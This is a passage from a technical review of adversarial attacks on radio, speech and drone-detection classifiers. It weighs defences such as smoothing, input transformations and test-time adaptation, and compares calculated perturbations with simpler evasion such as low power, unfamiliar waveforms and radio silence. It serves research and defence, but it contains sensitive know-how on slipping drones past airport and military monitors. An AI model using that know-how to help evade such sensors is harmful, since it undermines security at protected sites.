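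The middle term is 24 dB for 128 samples, which equals the advantage that a gradient perturbation has over white noise in a linear model with 256 inputs. Tolerance to random noise is therefore weak evidence that a model will tolerate a perturbation in the one direction an attacker would choose.

More noise extends the guarantee but makes the signal harder to recognise. Reaching a PSR of −10 dB with the same shares would take an SNR of about −12 dB. Even at an SNR of −10 dB, the 14 networks that Ijaz and Aafaq compared were right no more than a quarter of the time. Greater agreement between the noisy copies also extends the guarantee. If all of 100,000 copies received the same label, p_A would be above 0.9999 with 99.9% confidence, and at an SNR of 3 dB the guarantee would reach a PSR of about −15.5 dB. Classifying that many copies takes a lot of computing for one recording of 128 samples,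 and the guarantee means only that the label won't change, so the label could still be wrong.

Bahramali and colleagues tested smoothing against their generator with only 10 or 20 copies per recording, and let the classifier abstain when the vote was too close for 95% confidence. In the best case, it answered for only half the recordings and was right on 90% of those, so it labelled 45% of all recordings correctly. It abstained so often partly because there were so few copies. With ten votes split between two labels, a standard two-sided test requires at least nine for the winner.

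### Do input transformations work better for speech?

In radio, researchers have tested adversarial training, distillation and rejection with attacks computed against the defended model. Speech researchers have run harder tests on defences that alter the input, with mixed results.

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transform a recording, transcribe both versions and raise an alarm if the transcripts differ too much. An ordinary recording should give nearly the same text twice, while a delicate perturbation should not survive the change. The attacker in their adaptive test must therefore make both versions produce the chosen phrase t:

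$$\min_r\ c\,\lVert r\rVert_2^2+\ell\big(f(x+r),t\big)+\ell\big(f(g(x+r)),t\big),$$

where g is the transformation. If g has no usable gradient, the attacker runs the real transformation forwards and uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

The table shows how strong the perturbation was when the detector did no better than guessing. The figures compare peak values instead of average power, so they are not exactly PSRs.

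| Transformation | Perturbation peak relative to speech peak |
|---|---|
| None (attack on the recogniser alone) | −45 dB |
| Filtering | −44 dB |
| Rounding the samples | −37 dB |
| Lowering and restoring the sampling rate | −33 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | −17 dB |
| Mel spectrogram and back | −15 dB |

The last two transformations rebuild the sound from a compact description based on how people speak or hear. Linear predictive coding keeps filter coefficients and supplies an artificial sound source. A mel spectrogram keeps the strength of each frequency band and discards phase. With perturbations at −29 dB, about as loud as the background in a quiet room, the mel version still correctly classified 95.5% of recordings as attacked or clean.

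Hussain and colleagues argue that input transformations, which adaptive attacks easily defeat in vision, are harder to bypass in speech. An attack on an image classifier needs to produce only one wrong label before and after the transformation, while an attack on speech recognition must get every part of a phrase right both times. This argument applies to attackers who want a particular phrase. It gives little reason to expect that transformations will protect radio classifiers, which produce a single label.

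Speaker recognition is a closer parallel, because it also produces one label per recording. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, tested 22 transformations and found that most failed against adaptive attacks. Some audio compression formats resisted attacks that replaced the compression step with a smooth approximation, but a better approximation might succeed. The strongest defence compressed the speech features inside the recogniser and added adversarial training. Compared with adversarial training alone, it raised accuracy by 13.6% and made attacks require about a hundred times as much computation.

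*Beyond Waveform Robustness* later tested WaveGuard's processing as a way to clean speech before a Whisper model transcribed it, rather than to detect attacks. The paper's attack on speech features produced a word error rate of 57%, compared with 6.8% for clean speech. An existing attack that adds an ordinary perturbation reached 55%, while projected gradient descent reached only 15%. None of the attacks was designed to get around the defence. The test counted any wrong word, so the result does not contradict Hussain and colleagues' argument about chosen phrases, but it does show that the cleaning step fails against attackers who only want to cause errors.

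The same experiments show that adversarial training can give only narrow protection. It cut the error rate under projected gradient descent from 61% to about 9%, but the attack on speech features still caused an error rate of about 70%. That attack rebuilds the entire waveform, so its changes are not limited to the small additions the model had learned to resist.

### Models that adapt to their channel

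Radio classifiers lose accuracy when the channel differs from the one in their training data. One remedy, test-time adaptation, adjusts the model to each new batch of unlabelled recordings. The simplest version updates the averages that the network uses to normalise its internal values. Other versions also adjust weights to make the model's predictions more confident, on the assumption that confident predictions are usually right.

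One recording can affect the label of another because the network subtracts a batch-wide average from each recording's internal values. If an attacker controls a share q of a batch and shifts the average of some internal value by Δ in those recordings, the average for the whole batch moves by qΔ, and so does the amount subtracted from recordings the attacker never touched.

*ADA* (Rifat, De Lucia and colleagues) presents an attack based on this principle. The attack perturbs a few recordings so that the features of the others move towards a common centre, where the classes are hard to separate. It also keeps the model confident about the perturbed recordings, because some adaptation methods discard uncertain ones. The attacker needs the model's weights from before the adaptation and must be able to see the other recordings, but doesn't need their labels or need to know which adaptation method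 is used.

The tests used RML2018.01A in batches of 64 and measured accuracy only on the unperturbed recordings. With 10% of each batch perturbed, TENT, a widely used adaptation method, did 9% worse than the same model without adaptation. With 40% perturbed, all three adaptation methods did no better than guessing. When the attacker controlled 20% of each batch, the attack did up to 20.3% more damage than an earlier attack designed for images, but only 3% more against a method that discards uncertain recordings.

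Rifat and colleagues altered the stored recordings directly. The attack should suit radio well in one respect, because a monitor adapts to whatever it receives and anyone with a transmitter can add recordings to its batches. But the published method computes its perturbations from the other recordings in the batch, and an attacker on the air would have to transmit before knowing what those would be.

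## Would a real attacker use these methods instead of jamming or imitation?

Someone who flies a drone over an airbase wants the flight to go unnoticed and doesn't care whether a neural network made a mistake. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue from cases in computer security that attackers use simple tactics when these are enough, and that companies therefore give little priority to defences against adversarial examples. Radio offers many simple tactics, most of which require no knowledge of the monitor's model.

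### Simpler ways to avoid a monitor

A sender can hide from a monitor by transmitting at lower power. In open space, a 10 dB cut reduces the range for a given SNR to about a third, so this works best when the intended receiver is much closer than the monitor. Flowers and colleagues found that a 16-QAM sender could hide better this way than with a strong perturbation.

An attacker may also be able to evade detection with an unfamiliar waveform. Most radio-based drone detectors can reliably identify a drone only if its signal is already in their database, according to GPS World's *DroneShield unveils RF intelligence engine*. A person who builds a drone with a new kind of radio link could get past such a detector without computing an adversarial example, although the owner of an ordinary commercial drone can't easily change its link. A third option is to have the drone follow a programmed route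 without transmitting, because a passive detector finds a drone only while it communicates by radio, according to Spider's Web's *Drona wcale nie trzeba widzieć* (2026), which describes a university prototype.

Evidence that attackers prefer simple methods comes mainly from phishing, the use of fake web pages to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained about 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's deep-learning detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that have been known for decades.

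This sample could easily have missed these attacks, because it contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A perturbation that pushes a page well past the decision boundary makes the detector misclassify it with high confidence, so the page never reaches an analyst.

Apruzzese and colleagues also object to how researchers measure an attack's cost. They found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a practitioner who says that computing an adversarial example is cheap and that the expense is in building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. In radio, the attacker also has to train a surrogate on intercepted signals and often has to estimate the channel to a monitor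 that never transmits.

In a direct-access attack, the attacker has already broken into the receiver and could do worse things than fool its classifier. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that ordinary hacking of an AI system is often more practical than a calculated perturbation for anyone with that access.

### RAND's comparison

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from the research organisation RAND, is the most direct comparison of calculated and simple attacks. It considers how an enemy might hide from military AI that analyses aerial images, radar images and intercepted communications, and concludes that calculated attacks are less dangerous than academic research implies, because they require too much knowledge and easier methods often work better.

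Their evidence on communications comes from Mandarin recordings of 100 speakers. A neural network had to identify the speaker after the researchers altered each recording in one of four ways.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated perturbation | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate by 10% significantly lowered accuracy, and people could not hear the difference. A defender could train the network on several sampling rates.

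The table probably understates what a calculated attack can do. The researchers computed the perturbations with Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech transcription but tested them on a network that identifies speakers. The perturbations had to transfer to a different model, although RAND presents the test as a best case for the attacker. Perturbations computed on the speaker-identification network would probably have done more damage. The researchers also don't report the power of the static or the perturbations, so the two may have had very different PSRs.

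The calculated attack's one advantage in these tests was that its recordings were much harder to distinguish from the originals when the researchers plotted all the recordings by their main statistical differences. The recordings altered in the three simple ways formed separate groups in the plot.

RAND's own experiment on small photographs gives little support to its claim that attackers need a lot of knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge of an image classifier reduced its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and an attacker with different training data and the wrong architecture still reduced it to 18%. However, both sets of training images came from the same public collection, an advantage a radio attacker would probably lack.

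RAND's argument about radar is more persuasive. Some transmitters can add false information to a radar image, which may fool human analysts as well as neural networks. Zhang and colleagues argue that it would make no sense for an attacker with such a transmitter to use noise that fools only the network. The same reasoning favours low power or radio silence over a perturbation, because a signal too weak to detect is hidden from analysts as well as networks.

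RAND did not study electronic intelligence (radar and other emissions that aren't communications), partly because voice recordings were easier to obtain. The study also left out decoys. It therefore provides little direct evidence on modulation classifiers or radio fingerprinting.

### Getting past the rest of the system

A working monitor usually has more parts than the network that researchers attack. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and an attacker has to get past all of them. In a radio monitor, a simple energy detector might come before the classifier. A perturbation can change the label the classifier gives a signal, but it doesn't hide the transmission from the energy detector because it adds power to the band.

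Other sensors may also notice the target, since a perturbation sent by radio does not hide a drone from a camera. But combining sensors helps only if the system handles conflicting readings well. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, when two of its three types of sensor failed to recognise her and a majority vote would therefore have missed her.

The monitor also gets many chances to detect the same target. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if an attack on a 30-frame-per-second video fooled the classifier 99% of the time, the classifier would still recognise the target about once every 3.3 seconds. In one result from the drone experiments, Faster R-CNN missed 87.5% of the target's transmissions at 7 m. If a drone sent ten bursts a second, that detector would still find more than one a second on average.

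This argument assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when the attacker repeats one perturbation against one model. Most of the YOLO detectors missed every transmission from the target. Repetition also helps the monitor less when it has to choose between labels, because a few correct answers can be outvoted by many wrong ones that agree.

Human analysts help more against attacks that cause false detections than against attacks that hide signals. In RAND's scenario, analysts only have time to check what the AI has detected, so they might recognise a decoy or a false alarm, but they would never see a signal that the AI had missed.

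### What jamming and imitation cannot do

Noise strong enough to defeat a classifier also interferes with communication. The modulation classifiers that Ijaz and Aafaq compared worked fairly well at an SNR of 0 dB but mostly failed at −10 dB. At −10 dB, with eight samples per symbol, an ordinary QPSK receiver without error correction would get about 19% of its bits wrong. A sender who wants to use the link must therefore keep most of the noise away from the intended receiver, and the noise also interferes with everyone else on the band.

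Adding noise can make a signal more likely to be detected. *How to Make 5G Communications "Invisible"* (2020) simulated a device that helps a sender hide from an eavesdropper who uses a classifier to tell signals from noise. A calculated perturbation made the classifier mistake the signal for noise, whereas Gaussian noise had almost no effect. For a 16-QAM signal at an SNR of 3 dB, stronger Gaussian noise made the classifier more likely to report a signal.

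Sandler and colleagues, whose research the US Navy funded, describe "smart jamming", in which one device transmits a universal perturbation on behalf of several others, including older radios that cannot alter their own signals. In their example of a drone swarm, only one drone carries the equipment. They expect smart jamming to use much less power than ordinary jamming and to leave wanted communication readable, but their hardware test used a shared clock and distances of a few metres.

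A perturbation can also be selective. Gazit and colleagues hid one model of drone while the detector still found most transmissions from the others. An operator will suspect jamming if the screen suddenly goes blank, but may not notice that one drone is missing.

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller note that reactive jamming, in which the jammer transmits only when it senses a particular signal, is very difficult to detect. An attacker can use it to block someone's packets, but not to hide a sender that still needs its own packets to arrive.

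Simple imitation also has limits. It is a poor substitute for adversarial examples against radio fingerprinting, which is designed to catch devices that copy another device's messages. In the FIRNet experiment, calculated filters fooled the classifier far more often than replayed recordings did, though the classifier's scores were used to calculate them.

| Method | What it requires | Main weakness |
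|---|---|---|
| Lower power | An intended receiver that can manage with a weaker signal | Shorter range |
| Unfamiliar waveform | A radio that can produce it | Some detectors flag unknown signals |
| Radio silence | A drone that can fly without a link | No live control or video |
| Continuous noise | High power at the monitor | Conspicuous and disrupts other users |
| Replaying a recording | A recording of a trusted device | Fingerprinting may detect the copy |
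| Calculated perturbation | A good surrogate and often an estimate of the channel | No sign of whether it has worked |

The last weakness may matter most to an attacker, because a drone operator would have to start the flight without knowing whether the perturbation would work. Transmitting at lower power or staying silent has more predictable effects. A calculated perturbation makes most sense when the sender must transmit a recognisable signal at normal power, or when the attacker wants to mislead a monitor without disrupting the band.

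Attackers can also combine methods. Under its *SABER* programme, the US military's research agency, DARPA, is assembling a team to attack military AI systems in realistic conditions. DARPA plans for the team to use physical changes, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare together.

### Where learned monitors are in use

Companies already sell AI-based radio monitors for detecting drones. In July 2026, the Australian manufacturer DroneShield released *RfAI-3*, which it calls an AI detection engine and which is designed to recognise both known and unknown drone signals. Earlier versions relied on a growing collection of recorded signals. Dedrone sells radio sensors alongside radar, cameras and acoustic sensors, and its *Counter-Drone Defense Solutions & Systems* lists airports, prisons and the military among its intended customers.

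DroneShield's RfAI-3 first looks for every transmission in the band and then compares each with known drones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Droneshield releases third generation RfAI focusing on wideband detection*. If nothing matches, it creates a new signature and shows the signal to the operator with a confidence assessment. This makes an unfamiliar waveform less useful as a disguise. A perturbation that only prevents a match could also fail, because the signal would still appear on the screen as unknown. The attacker would have to make the drone's signal resemble something harmless or also keep the first stage from detecting it. DroneShield's product description includes no test against such attacks, and Gazit and colleagues fooled their own detectors, not commercial ones.

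Buyers may want these systems partly because they require fewer staff, which also leaves fewer people who might notice an error. In an older report on a deal for Grand Forks Air Force Base in the US, Janes wrote that the AI in DroneShield's DroneSentry appealed to the customer because it had little effect on staffing.

These product descriptions show that companies sell learned monitors for drone detection, but not how the models work or how widely regulators and electronic-warfare units use similar ones. Sandler and colleagues wrote in 2022 that modulation classifiers are typically an early stage in interception systems and reactive jammers. They said neural networks were increasingly being considered for this task, not that armed forces had fielded them.

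### What can the lack of reported attacks show?

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed alleged real-world attacks, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and classified some as attacks that academics had carried out without malice. In 2025, DARPA wrote that adversarial AI attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reports no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this.

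None of these accounts describes an adversarial perturbation used against a working radio monitor, and they contain little about radio in particular. Even SABER's test systems are a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar (a laser-based sensor) and a drone with colour and thermal cameras, according to DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

For an attack to become public, someone has to notice it, identify the cause and publish the finding. If the probability of all three together is q, the probability that n independent attacks produce no public report is

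$$P(\text{no report})=(1-q)^n.$$

Suppose that operators notice one attack in ten, correctly explain half of those and publish a tenth of the explanations. Each attack then has a 0.5% chance of being publicly reported, and there is a 61% chance that a hundred attacks would produce no reports. About 600 attacks would be needed for a 95% chance of at least one report. These probabilities are invented, but they show why the lack of reports is reasonable evidence against frequent use and only weak evidence against occasional use.

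Each step could easily fail in practice. A missed drone leaves no entry in the detector's log, and a wrong label looks like an ordinary classifier error. Incident records are often basic even for detected drones. In *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*, Vincent (2026) reports that US service members on recent deployments logged sightings in spreadsheets, and nobody was assigned to look for connections between them. The source is Cory Siskind, whose company sells software for this purpose. Siskind also said that the head of US Northern Command had reported one or two incursions a day at military installations, but could not tell whether incursions were increasing or more systems were detecting them. Specific totals remain largely classified, and the military would have good reason to keep a successful attack on its detectors secret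 too.

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that their evidence cannot prove that attackers never compute gradients, and they call for forensic methods to identify adversarial examples after an attack. For radio, investigators would need the raw samples as well as the monitor's labels. A receiver like the one in the drone experiments takes 122.88 million samples a second, so at four bytes per I/Q sample it would produce about 42 terabytes of data a day.

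An investigator with such a recording should be able to find some perturbations. Gazit and colleagues repeated a waveform of 65,536 samples, which lasts 0.53 milliseconds at that rate. The investigator could compare the recording with a delayed copy of itself and look for a pattern that repeats at a fixed interval, although many ordinary transmissions also contain repeating patterns. An attacker who changed the perturbation each time, as Bahramali and colleagues proposed, would leave no such repetition.

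## Why has signal monitoring been studied less than vision?

In February 2019, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller wrote that research on adversarial examples for images was abundant, but that they knew of only one recent publication on radio. Radio research has grown a lot since then, yet general surveys of attacks on machine learning still barely mention it.

### How large is the gap?

Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, searched four bibliographic databases for papers from January 2012 to July 2022 on how well AI systems withstand attacks, noise and unfamiliar data. They then narrowed the results in stages.

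| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results | About 100,000 |
| After removing duplicates | 45,400 |
| After removing papers from before 2012 | 35,800 |
| After checking abstracts for relevance | 1,800 |
| Analysed | 560 |
| Summarised | 380 |

Vision papers greatly outnumbered those from every other area, including language, for both attacks and defences. The frequently used datasets listed in the survey's supplement are all image collections. MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) have 17 citations each.

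Tocchetti and colleagues do not say how many of the papers were about vision, and their totals are a poor guide to the size of the field. They ran 156 queries on each database and took at most 200 papers per query, which limited each database to 31,200 papers. They collected 31,000 from Google Scholar and 30,800 from Semantic Scholar, so the limit largely determined those totals.

The survey's selection process also worked against signal research. It excluded papers that required specialist knowledge of a field such as healthcare, and papers that used "robustness" in its signal-processing sense. It later dropped any topic whose keyword occurred only once, including "audio signal". These steps could have removed some studies of radio classifiers. The survey is still good evidence that vision dominates, but weaker evidence of how little radio research existed.

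A more recent survey gives radio no more coverage. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, cover more than twenty years of research. They started with 437 candidate sources and ended with 253 references, none with a title about classifying radio signals. Other signals appear, including speech, lidar, electricity use and heart traces. The datasets they cite include three of speech and two of heart and other body signals, but none of radio.

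Tekeste and colleagues acknowledge that research on image classification and language largely shaped their survey's categories. Their case study of connected devices comes closest to covering signal monitoring. There they warn of "over-the-air attacks", but their examples are voice commands hidden in songs and malicious software updates.

If 2% of the literature were about radio classifiers, and the 253 references were a random sample of it, the chance of finding none would be

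$$0.98^{253}\approx 0.006.$$

The references are not a random sample of the literature, because highly cited work was more likely to qualify and some entries are standards or datasets. Radio papers could make up more than 2% of the literature and still be missing from the references because few people outside the field cite them.

### Is the gap closing?

Radio research grew quickly from almost nothing. *Hacking the Waveform* (2020) said that the wireless community had taken up the subject "only very recently". The review by Adesina and colleagues, which first appeared that December and cites papers from 2021, has 18 entries in its table of attacks on modulation classifiers alone. New studies of drone detection, radio fingerprinting and defences appeared in 2025 and 2026.

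This growth doesn't show that radio is catching up, because the rest of the field was growing too. Tocchetti and colleagues found that the number of papers on robustness rose over the decade they studied. Neither general survey gives yearly totals for vision and radio, so the change in their ratio is unknown.

Attention has also moved to language models. Tekeste and colleagues describe a shift from small changes in input data to attacks such as prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model reads. In November 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that focuses on AI agents and has a separate index for attacks on them. NIST's announcement of the draft mentions neither images nor signals. Vision may be losing its dominance without radio gaining attention, although Tekeste and colleagues do list tests in realistic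 "physical and sensor-driven environments" among the priorities for the next year or two.

### Do machine-learning researchers see the radio papers?

Much of the radio research appears in communications journals. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* cites many papers from journals of the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers. Exceptions include the RAFA study, which appeared at a USENIX computer-systems conference.

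Tekeste and colleagues searched IEEE Xplore, the database that holds these journals, so they could have found the radio papers. Machine-learning researchers' not reading the journals may therefore not explain why they overlook radio.

Ideas seem to spread mostly from vision to signal monitoring. Vision researchers developed a variant of the fast gradient sign method that adds momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous one. *Hacking the Waveform* describes an early attack that used this variant against modulation classifiers, and the 2025 fingerprinting study also cites it. Tekeste and colleagues cite the original vision paper but none of the radio work that built on it.

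### A smaller field that started later

Part of the gap needs no special explanation, because there are fewer radio models to attack. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller called deep learning for radio signals "still embryonic" in 2019. Let N be the number of papers about models in a field and s the number of attack papers for each of them. The ratio of radio attack papers to vision attack papers is then

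$$\frac{N_{\text{radio}}}{N_{\text{vision}}}\times\frac{s_{\text{radio}}}{s_{\text{vision}}}.$$

If vision had fifty times as many papers about models as radio, it would have fifty times as many attack papers even if researchers in both fields took attacks equally seriously. Radio is neglected in a stronger sense only if it has fewer attack papers per model paper than vision, and neither survey provides the numbers to calculate this. The early history gives little sign of neglect, since Sadeghi and Larsson published their attack two years after O'Shea and West released the dataset it used.

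Other explanations are that radio is harder or less attractive to study. Many of the difficulties are well documented, but their effect on the amount of research is mostly conjecture. Tocchetti and colleagues present their suggestions only as possible explanations.

### Datasets

Radio researchers have complained about their data for years. *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning* (2020) ends by calling for more public datasets that are diverse and realistic. Some real recordings were available by then or soon afterwards. Adesina and colleagues cite large collections of Wi-Fi signals for radio fingerprinting and a set of drone remote-control signals.

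Studies of modulation classifiers have repeatedly used the simulated signals in RML2016.10a. This well-documented dependence helps explain why so many radio papers leave out real channels and receivers, but it probably doesn't explain why there has been so little radio research. A free dataset with a ready-made classifier makes it easy for anyone with a computer to publish an attack, so there might have been fewer radio papers without it.

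Better recordings would solve only part of the problem. An attack on a stored photograph needs the pixels, the correct label and a model. A realistic radio study also needs the attacker's channel to the receiver, which a recording of someone else's ordinary transmission doesn't contain. The researcher must also know which bits the sender transmitted to count bit errors.

Researchers also use the word "real" in different ways. *Hacking the Waveform* criticises an earlier study for using simulation without a real dataset, yet its own modulation tests use RML2018.01A, which Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller call synthetic. They also say that in the study that introduced the dataset, software generated the signals and receivers captured them over the air. Such data can have artificial content and a real channel, so researchers need to specify which parts are real.

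### Equipment, licences and secrecy

A physical test in vision can be as simple as printing a picture and photographing it. A radio test needs at least a transmitter and a receiver, and an attack on someone else's signal usually needs a third device. Most countries also regulate transmitters and forbid deliberate interference, though they leave some bands open to low-power devices. Researchers can test legally in those bands, in a shielded room or over a cable, but a cable removes the wireless channel they may want to study.

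These costs probably help explain why there are so few hardware experiments, but they can't explain a shortage of direct-access studies, which transmit nothing. The published experiments also used fairly ordinary equipment. Sandler and colleagues used two software-defined radios, and Liu and colleagues computed their perturbations on an inexpensive graphics card. Machine-learning groups are less likely than communications laboratories to have such equipment, which may be a bigger obstacle than its price.

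The effect of military secrecy is harder to assess. Armed forces have reasons to test their own monitors privately, and the surveys would miss any such work. Researchers may therefore have published less about radio without necessarily having studied it less. Some work with military or government ties is public, however. The US Navy funded the work of Sandler and colleagues, and Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller worked for Perspecta Labs, part of a US government contractor, when they published a scenario involving a military-style jammer.

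Secrecy and commercial confidentiality more clearly limit what outsiders can test. An academic can download a widely used image classifier but not the network inside a commercial drone detector. Researchers therefore publish attacks on models they trained themselves.

### Measuring a small change

Tocchetti and colleagues suggest that vision attracted more work partly because researchers have many ways to measure the distance between two images. In other kinds of data, it can be hard to say which perturbations are permissible. Radio, for example, had no accepted equivalent in 2019 of an image change that nobody can see.

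But the lack of a natural measure evidently doesn't keep a field small, because language has the same difficulty and is still widely studied. Replacing one word can change the meaning of a sentence, and no simple numerical limit captures this. Tocchetti and colleagues use the numerical representation of words as their example of a difficult case, yet Tekeste and colleagues count language among the most active areas of research.

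Vision's usual measures are imperfect too. Tekeste and colleagues cite evidence that a measure based on a neural network's internal features matches human judgement much better than the standard limits on pixel changes. Vision researchers used the pixel limits anyway, and they could compare results because so many used the same ones. Radio researchers had a simple measure from the start, the perturbation's power, but they report it in several ways. Two studies could both report a perturbation-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, but if the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was 10 dB in the first and 18 dB in the second, the first attacker used more than six times as much power relative to the signal.

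### No common test

Vision researchers can submit a defended model to RobustBench, a public leaderboard. According to Tekeste and colleagues, it has compared more than 80 models, using the same attack procedure and perturbation limit for each. The radio studies covered here have no equivalent. Many use the same dataset, but their networks, noise levels, attack strengths and assumptions about the attacker vary from study to study.

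The lack of a leaderboard for signal monitoring can't have caused the original gap in research, because RobustBench appeared several years after research on image attacks took off. It may slow progress now, since researchers have no obvious list of existing defences to compare a new one against.

A radio leaderboard would require choices that an image leaderboard can avoid. *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning* says that formal analysis first requires a clear model of the attacker. For stored images, that model can be just a limit on pixel changes and a statement of what the attacker knows about the classifier. For radio, it would also have to include the SNR, the perturbation-to-signal ratio at the classifier's input, and how well the attacker knows the channel and the signal's timing.

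A poor benchmark could make the existing problems worse. Tekeste and colleagues warn that defences can become specialised to the one type and size of perturbation that a benchmark tests. If a radio leaderboard tested only direct-access attacks on RML2016.10a, researchers would have an incentive to optimise defences for a setting that is already over-studied.

### Expertise and visibility

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller say that deep learning for radio requires knowledge of signal processing and of communications or radar. Researchers must decide even how to feed a signal to a network, because standard networks don't accept complex numbers. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller alternated the I and Q values (the real and imaginary parts) in one long list, whereas O'Shea and colleagues put them in two rows.

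An attack on stored samples takes much less expertise than one that has to survive transmission, for which specialist knowledge is essential. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller generated their perturbations for stored samples with CleverHans, an open-source library of standard attacks. The need for specialist knowledge, like the cost of equipment, should therefore reduce realistic experiments more than simple ones. For communications engineers, the barrier is learning how security researchers test a defence.

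Vision may also be more popular because anyone can see the mistake. A reader needs no training to know that a classifier is wrong when it labels a panda as a gibbon, but most people can't tell from a plot of a QPSK signal that a network is wrong to label it 8PSK. Even Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller's radio paper opens with a picture of a stop sign that a classifier mistakes for a yield sign. It is plausible that this difference attracted researchers, students or funding to vision, but this is conjecture.

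### Was vision a sensible place to start?

Concentrating on images arguably helped everyone. Images were plentiful, people could check the labels by eye, and researchers could test ideas without building anything. The resulting methods carried over to other data, and radio researchers adopted gradient attacks, universal perturbations, adversarial training and averaging over random distortions. If the same effort had gone into radio first, researchers might have spent much of it on channels and synchronisation before anyone understood the models' basic weakness.

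*Hacking the Waveform* disagrees, saying that the vision research applies only to "stationary" settings, where conditions do not keep changing as they do in a radio channel. This is too broad, since the printed turtle had already fooled a classifier from changing viewpoints, and standard gradient attacks work on stored radio samples. But vision research had no ready method for handling the random phase of a perturbation sent from a separate transmitter.

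Defences developed for images have carried over to signals less well than attacks have. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller argue that statistical tests for detecting perturbed images do not work for radio, because transmission destroys some of the statistics the tests need. Tekeste and colleagues give a similar example from electricity networks, where researchers successfully attacked adversarially trained forecasting models with perturbations designed around customers' normal patterns of use. Tekeste and colleagues conclude that training methods developed for still images do not necessarily protect models that use data that change over time.

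The field also began outside vision. Tekeste and colleagues trace it to fake fingerprints in 2002 and attacks on spam filters in 2004 and 2005, about a decade before the panda. They say the later surge of work on images led many people to date the subject from 2014, and that researchers have repeatedly rediscovered effects already known outside vision. The success of image research therefore doesn't prove that it had to come first, though that research did produce most of the tools radio researchers now use.

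### What the imbalance has cost

The evidence on defences has been weakened most. Researchers have tested adversarial training, distillation and denoising for modulation classifiers mainly on RML2016.10a and RML2018.01A. A defence that works on those signals may have learned features of the simulator, and it may also fail on unattacked signals altered by an unfamiliar channel.

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller's test for unusual ratios of peak to average power shows how this could happen. They expected the ratio to survive transmission because a channel treats high and low amplitudes equally. That is true when the signal takes a single path, since every sample is scaled by the same amount. Reflections are different. Take a simplified BPSK signal whose samples are all +1 or −1, so its peak and average power are equal. If a reflection arrives one sample late with half the amplitude, the received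 samples are ±1.5 or ±0.5, and for random data the ratio becomes

$$\frac{1.5^2}{1+0.5^2}=1.8,$$

an increase of about 2.6 dB without any attack. A monitor that had learned the normal ratio from clean signals on another channel might raise a false alarm. An equaliser could undo the reflection, and a real signal with several samples per symbol would change by a different amount. Tests with real transmissions through several rooms would show whether the problem is serious, but Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller used only the synthetic dataset.

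A small and scattered literature also makes it easier to miss earlier work, which may be why several radio papers have made competing or mistaken claims to be first.

People who run radio monitors get little help from the general literature either. Tekeste and colleagues connect research on attacks to the standards and regulations that organisations use to manage AI risks, with case studies on cars, hospitals, banks, language systems and connected devices. An engineer responsible for a spectrum monitor would learn from this work to test defences against adaptive attackers, but not that a perturbation's phase, timing and path through the air can determine whether it works.
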